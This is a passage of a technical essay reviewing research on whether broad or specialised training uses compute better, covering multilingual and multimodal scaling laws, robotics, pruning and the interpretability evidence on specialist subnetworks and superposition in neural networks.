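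Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, put a price on the curse. From 774 training runs, with networks of up to 8 billion parameters, they fitted this formula:

loss = E + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens per language. The fit gave φ = 0.11, so languages compete for parameters, and ψ = −0.04, so each language needs slightly less of its own text when others are present. Under this fit, covering r times as many languages at the same loss takes r^0.97 times as much compute. For four times as many languages, the network has to be 1.4 times as large and be trained on 2.74 times as much text, which comes to 3.8 times the compute.

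Four separate networks would take 4 times the compute of one, so sharing a network saves about 4%. The previous section's model gives the same result for four domains with about 68% in common. The exponent is so close to 1 that a modest error in the fit could mean separate networks take less compute. These results support claim 2 much more than claim 4, because breadth clearly takes more compute, but splitting the work by language changes the total little.

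The effect of adding a second language varies widely between pairs, which an average over languages doesn't show. Longpre and colleagues also trained networks on two languages in equal parts and measured how much text each network needed to match one trained on a single language. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training signals. A score of zero means the second language made no difference, and a negative score means it interfered. Scores averaged −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another, and English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Help often went only one way, and across all pairs there was no significant correlation between how much one language helped another and how much it was helped in return.

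Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, compared a small network trained on 50 languages with one trained on 200 to see how adding languages affects those already covered. Matching the first network's average loss on the original 50 languages took 1.92 times the compute, but 32 of them were still worse off. Training a network that did no worse on any of the 50 took 2.32 times the compute.

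That seems like much less compute than the 3.8 times in *ATLAS*, but the two figures measure different things. Dag's group gave more training time to languages with more available text, so the 150 new languages got on average only about a quarter as much as the old ones, and they didn't have to reach any particular standard. B(q), the number of languages at a given standard, therefore rose by less than a factor of four. Their networks also had separate experts, which reduce interference. With 32 experts instead of one shared block, the performance loss on 12 languages from adding 188 others was 83% smaller.

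Model size also matters after pre-training. *ATLAS* and the Dag study concern pre-training, whereas *English is Not All You Need* (2026) tests adding languages in post-training. More languages generally helped or did no harm. The one clear exception was the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on a task that involved calling software functions. Its performance improved up to four or five languages and then fell slightly, while the 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter models kept their gains.

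### Text, images and sound

Text, images and sound have less in common than two languages do, so interference should be stronger. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, asked whether it disappears as networks grow. In more than 250 runs, they trained networks on seven kinds of data, including speech, code and molecules, alone and in pairs. They then compared one network trained on two kinds with two networks of the same size trained on one kind each, with the same number of tokens of each kind. The two separate networks together use as much compute as the joint one, so neither side has an advantage in compute. Their formula for the joint network is:

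joint loss = average of the separate losses − C + A / N^α + B / D^β

C is the most that the two kinds of data can help each other. The last two terms represent competition, and both shrink as the network and its data grow. The joint network outperforms separate networks once these two terms add up to less than C. For speech and text, the formula predicted that the least compute needed to reach this point was 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, with about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a network with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and it outperformed the separate speech and text networks.

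Predicting this from networks no larger than 6.7 billion parameters is impressive. But if C is above zero, the formula allows only one long-run outcome, because the competition terms always shrink towards zero. The single large run supports the prediction for speech and text, while the crossing points for other pairs are extrapolations.

Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, used a different formula and found more lasting interference. In 268 runs they trained networks with up to 8.3 billion parameters on text, images and audio. They treat a network that shares its training among several kinds of data as if it were smaller:

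effective parameters = N × e^(c × (1 − h))

Here h is the share of the training data that belongs to the kind in question, and c measures how badly that kind suffers from sharing. If a kind of data makes up a tenth of the mixture, the results are:

| Kind of data | c | Parameters effectively available |
|---|---|---|
| Text | −0.46 | 66% |
| Images | −0.85 | 47% |
| Audio | −1.87 | 19% |

A second set of numbers measures how much each kind of data helps or hurts learning from another. Text and images interfere with each other, images interfere most with audio, and audio has no reliable effect on the other two. In one example, adding 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens has the same effect on text as removing about 51 billion (5%) of the text tokens. The image result combines two opposite effects, because text helped the networks describe pictures but made them worse at producing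 them.

In this formula, interference between text and images shrinks as the network grows but never becomes a benefit. Khandelwal's networks were all well below the 28 billion parameters at which Aghajanyan expected speech and text to start helping each other, so the two studies' results are compatible, but their predictions for larger networks differ. Only larger training runs could settle which prediction is right.

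Some of the apparent competition between text and images in training may come from differences in writing style. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 520 billion text tokens and about as many video tokens. It predicted ordinary web text slightly better than a network trained on the text alone, but slightly worse on a more unusual collection of notes. When they used captioned pictures instead of video, predictions of web text got worse. They suspect the captions were the cause, since captions read differently from ordinary web pages.

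However, Tong and colleagues gave text and images separate layers for part of the processing. This brought the network to 2.3 billion parameters, of which each token used 1.5 billion. When text and images shared those layers, results got worse for both. The good result with video therefore comes from a partly divided network, which is closer to claim 4 than a fully shared one would be. Adding video hardly reduced the network's text ability, but the joint network took about twice the compute of the text-only one.

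Training on text and images together can benefit one more than the other. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) kept the amount of image data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text. As the text increased, image understanding improved on every group of tests, and image generation also improved. When the researchers instead kept the text at 50 billion tokens and added data for image understanding, language scores fell slightly. Training the network to produce images had little effect on its other abilities. The image gains required up to five times as much training data, so they don't show that a developer who cares only about images should spend part of a fixed budget on text.

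Some tasks can't be divided between specialists. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) trained a network on pictures of handwritten digits and recordings of spoken ones. One of the network's tasks was to add a pictured digit to a spoken digit and give the last digit of the sum. Neither digit alone gives any information about the answer, so extra unpaired pictures and recordings didn't help. The network made no progress on this task until it had about 2,900 different pairs and had seen pairs about 40,000 times, counting repeats. The previous section's cost model leaves out tasks like this one, for which a developer has to train some part of the system on both kinds of data together.

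### Games and robots

Games were an early test of breadth because scores are easy to measure. In 2022 Kuang-Huei Lee and colleagues at Google trained networks called Multi-Game Decision Transformers on recorded play from 41 Atari games. A single network came close to human level across the games, and larger networks did better. But the recordings came from specialist programs that had each learned one game by trial and error. The generalist network learned by imitating these specialists, and its training compute doesn't include the compute used to train them, much as a distilled model's training compute doesn't include its teacher's.

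In *Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022), networks had to learn through their own trial and error. *Avalon* is a survival game with 20 tasks, such as climbing, hunting and building bridges, and the agent gains points only by eating. Climbing, descending and avoiding predators were each too hard for agents trained on that task alone. Agents trained on many tasks partly learned all three, and one method reached 23% of the average human score on climbing, 17% on descending and 60% on avoiding predators.

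The likely reason is that an untrained agent almost never reaches food at the top of a cliff, so it gets almost no reward to learn climbing from. Easier tasks teach it to walk to food, grab it and eat it, and it can then occasionally succeed on the cliff. Agents trained on the 16 basic tasks also did at least as well on four combined tasks as agents that had practised those combinations, although every agent did very badly on them by human standards.

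Robots add another difficulty, because each laboratory has its own machines and usually little data. In 2023 a large group of laboratories pooled recordings from 22 types of robot in a project called Open X-Embodiment. They trained RT-1-X, a small network with about 35 million parameters, on the pooled data. On tasks for which a laboratory had little data, RT-1-X succeeded about 50% more often on average than the laboratory's own method. Where a laboratory had plenty of data, it did no better than the same design trained on that robot alone. RT-2-X, a much larger network with 55 billion parameters, did better than the single-robot network even when data was plentiful. Size may not be the only reason, since RT-2-X had also learned from web images and text before training on robot data.

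A 2025 model from the company Physical Intelligence, π0.5, relied even more on data from elsewhere. Its developers wanted a mobile robot to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including other kinds of robot and the web. The model did much worse when the developers left out the data from other robots. Once its training data covered about 100 homes, it did almost as well in a new home as a version trained in that home. Varied training data can therefore largely replace data from the home where a robot will work.

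### Narrow skills that need broad training

In *Avalon*, the easier tasks seemed to prepare agents for the harder ones, but a survival game is too complicated to show exactly how. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) introduces a task in which the dependence between skills is known. The task extends the odd-or-even problem that Michaud had used to study how networks learn common skills before rare ones.

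The network receives 64 random binary digits and four switches, each with its own group of four digits. If one switch is on, the network has to output whether that switch's group contains an odd or an even number of ones. If all four are on, it has to do the same for the 16 digits in the four groups combined. The answer to this composite task follows directly from the answers to the four simple ones.

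Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on all five tasks and another 40 on the composite task alone. Twenty-seven of the broadly trained networks learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, most of them in fewer than 200 million. None of the narrowly trained networks did. These totals include examples of every task, so the broadly trained networks learned the composite task even though it made up only a fifth of their examples.

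The number of possible patterns explains the difference. There are 635,376 ways to choose 4 digits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Finding only some of the relevant digits doesn't help either, because knowing 15 of the 16 leaves the answer as uncertain as knowing none. A network that can already solve the four simple tasks only has to combine their answers.

Deeper networks did better, as this explanation would predict, since an early layer can solve the simple tasks and a later one can combine the results. With two hidden layers, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task, compared with 19 of 40 with one, and the deeper networks learned it much faster. But even the shallow networks did better with broad training than with narrow, so combining answers from layer to layer can't explain the whole benefit.

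Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and doubt that the effect is equally strong everywhere. They note that a self-driving car doesn't need to be trained on a large body of text. The four simple tasks in their experiment were also the components of the fifth, so a network trained on four unrelated tasks would have had no such advantage.

The experiment reveals a case in which claim 2 fails. If a developer wants only the composite skill, the known method that uses the least compute is to teach all five skills, so the other four require no extra compute. C(B, q) therefore stays level from one task to five instead of rising.

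### Cutting a specialist out of a generalist

A developer who needs broad training to create a skill could still get a specialist by training a general network and then pruning it, which means removing everything the skill doesn't use. Pruning would be simple if every skill had its own neurons. Michaud and colleagues tried it on networks that had learned two separate families of odd-or-even tasks, each with three simple tasks and one composite task. They removed the neurons that mattered least to the first composite task and checked how this affected both composite tasks.

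Accuracy on the first task soon collapsed. A little more training restored it, but in many networks some of the second skill could also be recovered, even after the heaviest pruning that the first skill could survive. The two skills shared many neurons. The amount of overlap varied a lot between networks, although they all trained on the same kind of data.

Training the network on the first composite task before pruning it, with a penalty on each neuron's weights, separated the two skills more cleanly. The penalty pushes all the weights of unneeded neurons towards zero. Pruning could then remove more neurons without losing the first skill, and the second skill could not be recovered.

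Next they tried to make a small network that recognises only even handwritten digits, starting from a general network with two layers of 1,200 neurons. They required 97% accuracy and recorded how many neurons and training examples each method needed. Pruning the general network did better than training a small network from scratch or distilling the general network into a small one. Only heavy pruning reliably reached 97% with fewer than 25 neurons.

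The last experiment turned Meta's language model Llama-3.2-1B into a specialist in the programming language Python. Removing neurons raised its loss sharply, but a little further training on Python reversed the increase. This method took much less data than training a new network of the same final size from scratch or distilling one from a model with 8 billion parameters.

After enough further training, models that had lost random parts did about as well as models that had lost the parts least relevant to Python. That would be surprising if Python skills occupied their own region, because random pruning would damage that region while targeted pruning spared it. However, the measure of relevance was only approximate, and Michaud and colleagues note that a more sophisticated pruning method might separate skills better. They also didn't test what else the pruned Python models could do.

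Pruning can produce a specialist with little additional training only if somebody has already trained the generalist. The data savings leave out Llama's original training, so they are weak evidence of the least compute needed to train a Python specialist from scratch. They do suggest that a small network can hold a skill that it would struggle to learn by itself, so the compute needed to learn a skill can differ from the compute needed to run it.

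### General models against purpose-built ones

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) directly compares a specialist with a later generalist. The specialist, o1-ioi, was built for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition for school students. OpenAI trained its general model o1 further on programming and added a hand-designed procedure for the competition. For each part of a problem, the system wrote 10,000 candidate programs, grouped similar ones, tested them and submitted up to 50. The generalist, o3, had no such procedure.

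| Model | Rating on Codeforces, a contest website | Olympiad score in 2024, with 50 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (general) | 1,673 | |
| o1-ioi (specialised) | 2,214 | 213 |
| o3 (general) | 2,724 | 396 |

The specialist, o1-ioi, scored near the middle of the human contestants, and o3 scored high enough for a gold medal. OpenAI also noticed that o3 had learned to check its own work, for example by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its answers with those of a faster one. Engineers had built that kind of checking into o1-ioi by hand.

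The two comparisons in the table have opposite results. Specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points, so specialisation clearly helped when the starting model was the same. The newer model, o3, scored another 510 points higher without the hand-built procedure. But o3 had more training than o1, and that training also rewarded it for solving programming problems. The study is good evidence that more general training can overtake a specialist built from an earlier model. It doesn't test whether a specialised o3 would have beaten the ordinary one, though o1's gain from specialisation suggests that it might have.

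Specialised models related to AlphaFold have dominated protein design. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general GPT-6 models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs attached to all five kinds of target. About 11% of the designs attached to a target, according to a summary by UA.News. Specialised models helped to supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so that rate reflects the combined system rather than the general model alone. Even so, the result shows that generalists have made considerable progress in a field that once seemed to need its own kind of network.

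A small specialist can still be the better choice when running costs matter. In *Projected Language Models*, Grangier, Katharopoulos and colleagues compared language models with 126 million and 771 million parameters on nine kinds of text, including legal documents, medical abstracts and film subtitles. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between, so lower is better.

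| Tokens from the field itself | Small model | Small model without general training | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 | | 28.1 |
| 1 million | 18.2 | 227.1 | 14.4 |
| 8 million | 14.8 | 45.6 | 12.5 |
| 64 million | 12.0 | 17.6 | 10.0 |

After training on a million tokens from a field, about ten books' worth, the small model scored 18.2, while the large model with only general training scored 28.1 (lower is better). The small model also cost about a quarter as much to run. For a company that processes medical abstracts all day and can't afford the larger model, the specialist is the better choice.

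The large model again performs better once it gets the same extra training. The small one also owes nearly all its ability to general text. Without the general training, its perplexity on the same million tokens was 227. Almost all the compute used to train this successful specialist went into general training, which took up to 530 hours on a graphics chip, while the million specialised tokens took about a minute. These models are tiny by the standards of 2026, but developers still commonly make specialists in the same two steps, general training followed by specialised training.

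### When breadth helps and when it hurts

In the table above, general training matters less as the amount of specialised text increases. With a million tokens of specialised text, leaving out general training multiplies the small model's perplexity by 12, while with 64 million it multiplies it by only about 1.5. With enough specialised text, the model without general training might do as well as the one with it.

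Longpre and colleagues found such a crossing point for languages. They trained networks with 2 billion parameters on a single language, starting either from scratch or from a general network already trained on many languages. The general start was better at first, but after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language, the network trained from scratch overtook it. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the general network, which favors the general start. Longpre and colleagues have no firm explanation for why the general start becomes a disadvantage.

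Dag and colleagues saw a similar reversal during training. In networks that used 590 million parameters per token, training on 200 languages at first gave better results on 12 of them than training on those 12 alone, with the same amount of text from each, but later it gave worse results. A plausible reason is that early in training a network has not yet learned basic patterns that many languages share, so text in any of them helps. Later it needs its parameters for the details of each language, and 200 languages have far more details than 12. Extra parameters should then delay the reversal. In networks with 32 experts, which have more parameters in total, the reversal came after about 2.7 times as much compute.

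Training on many tasks therefore tends to improve performance on a task that has little data of its own, builds on other skills, or combines several kinds of input. It tends to reduce performance when the task has plenty of data, the other tasks have little in common with it, and the network is small relative to what it has to learn. A larger network reduces the harm in nearly all these experiments, but it also takes more compute, so this result is not an argument against claim 2.

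Applying these findings to leading AI models is an extrapolation. The largest joint run described here, Aghajanyan's speech and text network, used about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, some 50,000 times less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If the pattern holds, specialists should remain competitive longest in fields where data are almost unlimited. A Go program can generate as many games as its developer can pay for by playing against itself, so training on other subjects would help it little. Medicine, law and household robotics lack such a supply of data, so developers in those fields will usually do better to start with a generalist.

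## Whether trained networks contain specialist parts

A dense network can learn many languages or games without being given a separate part for each, but training might still divide it into such parts. If dense networks regularly formed specialist subnetworks on their own, that would be some evidence for claim 4, because it would suggest that specialists help a broad network reach a low error. Specialists would seem optional if dense networks did well while using nearly all their parts for every task.

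The pruning experiments by Michaud and colleagues had mixed results, since the overlap between two unrelated skills varied a lot from network to network. Other researchers have looked for specialist parts more directly.

### How to look for a specialist part

The most direct test for a specialist part is a lesion, named after the brain injuries it imitates. A researcher scores every unit by how much it matters to task X, sets the outputs of the highest-scoring 1% to zero, and tests the damaged network on X and on another task, Y. If performance drops on X but not on Y, the network seems to have a specialist part for X. But any damage might hurt X more than Y, so researchers also look for other units whose removal harms Y but not X, a result called a double dissociation. They should also switch off the same number of random units for comparison.

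Setting a unit's output to zero can give misleading results. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that a unit's normal output is seldom zero. Zeroing it therefore gives later layers a value unlike any they received in training, and the network may fail for that reason even if the unit did nothing useful. A safer method is to replace the unit's output with its output on a similar input. To study how a model matches verbs to subjects, for example, researchers run it on "The keys on the cabinet" and on "The key on the cabinet", then exchange a unit's output between the two runs. If the model now favors "is" after "The keys on the cabinet", the unit helps carry the information that the subject is plural.

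A lesion can show that some units are necessary for a task, but not that they are enough to do it. To find a part that is enough, researchers can learn a mask, a set of on-off switches, one for each weight. They freeze the trained weights and train the switches to turn off as many weights as possible while the network still does one task well. The weights left on form a subnetwork that can do the task alone. If the masks for two tasks keep mostly different weights, the tasks seem to use different parts.

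Masks have two weaknesses. Two masks can differ by chance when several sets of weights would work equally well, so researchers need to know how much masks vary when the task stays the same. Choosing weights is also a kind of training, and a large network contains so many possible subnetworks that a mask may assemble one for a task the network never learned.

Researchers can instead use clustering, in which they measure how much each unit's output varies during each task and group units with similar profiles. But clustering programs find groups in almost any data, and a unit can respond to something without helping the network perform any task. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* describes experiments in which units in untrained networks with random weights responded selectively to faces or to the number of items in a picture.

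This problem affects more than clustering. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and the standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that research on neural networks has a similar problem, since several popular methods, even some that intervene in the network, can give plausible explanations of untrained networks. The most convincing studies of specialisation therefore combine clustering with lesions and compare trained networks with untrained ones.

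### Faces, objects and remembered directions

In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2022), Dobs, Martinez and colleagues trained image networks to recognise faces, objects or both. Networks trained on only one task did poorly on the other. Those trained on both formed largely separate systems for faces and objects, although nothing in their design reserved units for either. When the researchers switched off the units most important to one task, performance on that task fell far more than on the other. The processing of other image categories also separated, to varying degrees.

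The separation resembles the face patch in the human brain. But with only two tasks, faces and objects, it is hard to tell whether a network's parts specialize in whole tasks or in the steps that tasks require.

In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, whose units feed activity back to one another and so can hold a memory, on 20 tasks, most of them common in experiments on animals. In one task, the network receives a direction, holds it in memory for a while and then points that way. In another version it has to point the opposite way. After training, the units fell into clusters that were each active in several related tasks. Switching off one cluster harmed performance on the tasks that involved pointing the opposite way and left most others intact.

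Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) worked out why in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, using 15 such tasks. A network stored a direction by settling into one of a ring of stable states, each corresponding to a different direction. It used the same ring for different tasks. One cluster of units turned the ring after the delay so that the stored direction could reach the output, and switching off this cluster impaired performance only on tasks with a delayed response. A few tasks had steps so unlike the rest that the network developed separate clusters for them.

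When Driscoll and colleagues trained networks almost ten times as large on two tasks, the tasks still shared parts, which suggests that small networks don't share parts only because they are short of room. The clusters can't have come from the network's design or the inputs alone, because the pattern was much weaker in untrained networks.

Whether these clusters count as specialists depends on what "one kind of work" means. The ring does a single operation, but many kinds of task need it, and a network that lost it would fail at all of them. That fits quite well with Cannell's description of a system that combines specialists, but less well with the idea of separate parts for medicine, law and chess. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* found that networks trained on five decision tasks had a cluster shared by the tasks and other clusters specialised for some of them.

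The division also depends on the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's total input into its output. Yang's group trained 256 networks with different settings, and the number of clusters depended mostly on the activation function. Among networks whose units' outputs couldn't be negative and had no upper limit, more than 80% formed over five clusters. About 80% of those whose units' outputs levelled off formed only two, the fewest the method could report. Driscoll and colleagues did find similar clusters in one type of network whose units' outputs level off but can be negative. Each cluster was a pattern across many units rather than a separate set of units, so a method that examines one unit at a time couldn't detect it.

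### Language models

In 2024 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues searched language models with the method that brain researchers use to find language areas. They gave the models ordinary sentences and lists of non-words, and picked the units that responded more strongly to the sentences. Switching off these units damaged the models' language far more than switching off random units.

The same approach has worked less well for other abilities. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) looked for units specialised for mathematics and for reasoning about what other people believe. They tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 billion to 90 billion parameters. In these models, a strong response was a poor sign of what a unit was for. Switching off the units that had responded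 least sometimes did more damage than switching off those that had responded most. Units chosen for mathematics often mattered more to reasoning about beliefs than the units chosen for reasoning about beliefs.

For grammar the evidence is better, but only for small groups of units. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found that various kinds of agreement, such as that between subject and verb, rely on many of the same units. This table gives the average loss of performance on a grammar test after switching units off:

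| Share of units switched off | Units chosen for agreement | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34% | 0.97% |
| 5% | 15.17% | 12.72% |

Switching off the chosen units has five and a half times the effect of switching off random ones when 0.5% of units are off. The difference almost disappears at 5%, so most of the model's grammar can't be confined to a small region. A grammar test also can't show whether the chosen units are specialists, because they may be just as important for arithmetic.

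Hanna and colleagues compared whole circuits for ten tasks in five language models. A circuit is the smallest part of a network that can do a task when researchers disrupt everything outside it, and it is usually no more than 5% of the network. Five tasks were about the form of language, such as grammar, and five were about using it, such as reasoning and recalling facts. The circuits for form overlapped little with one another or with the circuits for use. If the models had a language region like the brain's, the circuits for form should have overlapped heavily with one another and hardly at all with the rest.

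When Hanna and colleagues tested each circuit on the other tasks, they did find a division between form and use. Circuits for a task about form did better on other tasks about form than on tasks about use, and vice versa. Circuits with few parts in common can therefore still be partly interchangeable, possibly because the models contain several parts that do similar work.

In 2021 Róbert Csordás, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Jürgen Schmidhuber found clearer cases of such duplication using learned masks. They tested whether networks kept different functions apart and reused the same function wherever it was needed. The networks often separated functions but failed to reuse them. In one test, a network had to add two pairs of numbers, each with its own inputs and outputs, and it largely learned addition twice. In other cases they found different skills mixed together in the same weights.

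This matters for claim 4 because learning a common skill more than once takes extra compute, as in the cost model with ten domains. A specialist part that forms by itself may therefore waste compute rather than save it. Driscoll's networks did reuse parts, so duplication is not inevitable. But their tasks used the same inputs and outputs, which makes reuse easier than it was for the two additions.

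### Separate parts for English and Chinese

Languages offer a cleaner test because researchers can tell which text belongs to which language. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) trained a model further on each of several languages and recorded which parameters mattered to each. Zeroing the parameters that mattered to all the languages raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude, while zeroing those that mattered mainly to one did more selective damage. The models seem to have a shared core with smaller parts for particular languages. Some of the damage from removing the core may be an artifact of using zeros, though, because Hanna and colleagues' warning about outputs also applies to parameters.

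*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports the effects of switching off units important to English or Chinese in 17 models. Switching off the units most important to Chinese harmed Chinese more than English in every model. Switching off the units most important to English reliably harmed English more than Chinese in only five models, so just those five showed a full double dissociation.

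Chinese may be easier to disrupt, but that doesn't fully explain the results. If it did, the English lesion would also harm Chinese more, by about the same amount, and the two differences would cancel when added together. Instead, their sum was above zero in all 17 models. The modest result that held in every check is that most models have some parts tied to a particular language. Which language stands out, and how clearly, depends on how the researchers measured a unit's importance.

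### Superposition

The behavior of individual neurons once seemed to rule out a clean division into specialist parts. Anthropic (2023) describes a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing each feature as a pattern across several neurons. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* traces the idea to work at Anthropic in 2022.

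For example, a layer with two neurons can represent three features, such as French, chess and rain. The outputs of the two neurons define a point on a plane, and each feature gets its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two. To detect a feature, the next layer measures how far the point lies in that feature's direction and treats negative results as zero. If only French is present, French measures 1 and the other two measure −0.5, which counts as zero. The same holds for chess and rain, so the next layer detects each feature without error when it is the only one present.

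If French and chess are present together, each measures only 0.5. Superposition therefore works best for features that seldom occur together, which will often come from unrelated subjects. A network that used superposition heavily would store chess and French in the same neurons because they have little to do with each other. Lesions would then separate unrelated tasks less clearly, even though the network represents them by different patterns.

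Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire helped find the early evidence for superposition. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread that evidence. Cammarata returned to InceptionV1, the image network with the cat-and-car neuron, in which almost no last-layer neurons were easy to understand. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer design features that help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of last-layer neurons were easy to understand. If the old network had mixed its concepts because it lacked room, a new design of the same size shouldn't have fixed the problem.

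Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. In a small network, one neuron covers many kinds of car, while in a large one, separate neurons cover particular kinds. Having less room therefore produces broader concepts rather than arbitrary mixtures. Counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Some odd combinations developed in stages. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original letters.

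The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on how weak a response still counts and on what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the whole argument a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata also worked on, gives firmer measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron outputs in the experts active on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues also wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Another model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. Most neurons had a single dominant role, but Tigges and colleagues accept that some really are polysemantic.

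Those measurements come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 models and allowed each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed still rose, from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense models, though by much less.

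The reply also gives reason to doubt how selective neurons are inside experts. In two mixtures of experts, neurons seemed highly selective when inneratom-ai measured them only on the tokens sent to their expert. But sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the effect came from the sorting. Nobody has run that check on the model Tigges and colleagues used.

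Work at Anthropic supports part of Cammarata's view. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what a neuron adds to a model's output, not only what makes it respond. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Facts were still spread across neurons, and the researchers usually had to change many of them before a model got a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

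Together these studies suggest that arbitrary mixing is much less common than researchers believed in 2023. They don't rule out superposition, and the strongest evidence about limited capacity comes from an image network.

### Why one job does not make a specialist

Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has a single function, but the model uses it for both computer security and religion. Disabling it could make the model slightly worse at both subjects but would not remove its knowledge of either.

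The same can be true of groups of neurons. Suppose every neuron has a single job, and a medical question and a legal question each use 1,000 neurons. If 900 of those neurons are the same, because both questions need grammar and general knowledge, the network has no substantial separate medical part, but it does have one if only 50 are the same. The proportion of neurons with one job is 100% in both cases.

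Measurements of sparsity also don't show whether a network contains specialist parts. A model that needs only 8% of its neurons for each token could use a different combination every time, with many of the same neurons involved in unrelated tasks. To find specialist subnetworks, researchers would have to record which neurons matter across many kinds of task, then switch off whole groups to see what fails.

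A specialist subnetwork also does not need neurons that each do only one job. In the networks that allowed negative outputs, Driscoll and colleagues found specialised patterns that overlapped in the same units. Whether neurons specialise is therefore largely independent of whether subnetworks do, and the 2026 findings mostly answer the question about neurons.

They do give researchers better tools for the latter. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model matches verbs to subjects. A set that small is easy to test on other tasks. Like the ring in Driscoll's networks, it would probably do one operation for nearly every topic, since medical and legal sentences both need verbs that agree.

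### When separate parts form

Some training conditions make separate parts more likely. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon used simulated evolution to design small logic circuits. One goal was to compute whether X differs from Y and Z differs from W. With that goal alone, evolution produced tangled circuits in which no part had a clear function. When they instead alternated every few generations between this goal and a version with "or" in place of "and", evolution produced a separate part for each comparison, because both goals used the same comparisons and differed only in the last step.

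Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson showed in 2013 that separate parts can evolve even when the goal stays the same. They evolved networks that had to recognise patterns on the left and right sides of a small artificial eye. Networks selected only for performance did not divide into separate parts. When selection also penalised connections, evolution tended to produce a separate part for each side. This resembles the wiring argument about large brains, but here the penalty can reduce operations as well as space, because a network with fewer connections does fewer multiplications.

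Both experiments used simulated evolution on tiny networks. Standard language model training has neither condition in the same form. The model predicts the next token throughout pre-training, and a weight that contributes almost nothing takes as much compute as one that contributes a lot. The penalty on weights that Michaud and colleagues used before pruning is closer to a connection cost, and it separated two skills more cleanly.

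In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically when separate parts help a network handle new cases. In one of their problems, eight objects differ in size, shape and colour, with two options for each. The network receives an object's three features and its position, which no other object shares. It must produce some outputs that depend only on the features and others that are unique to each object.

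Three suitable examples are enough to learn the feature-based outputs, because there are only three things to learn. Four objects picked at random include three suitable ones 91% of the time. Learning the unique outputs requires seeing all eight objects, since nothing learned about one helps with another. A network that learned the two kinds of output separately could therefore usually get the feature-based ones right for all eight objects after seeing four.

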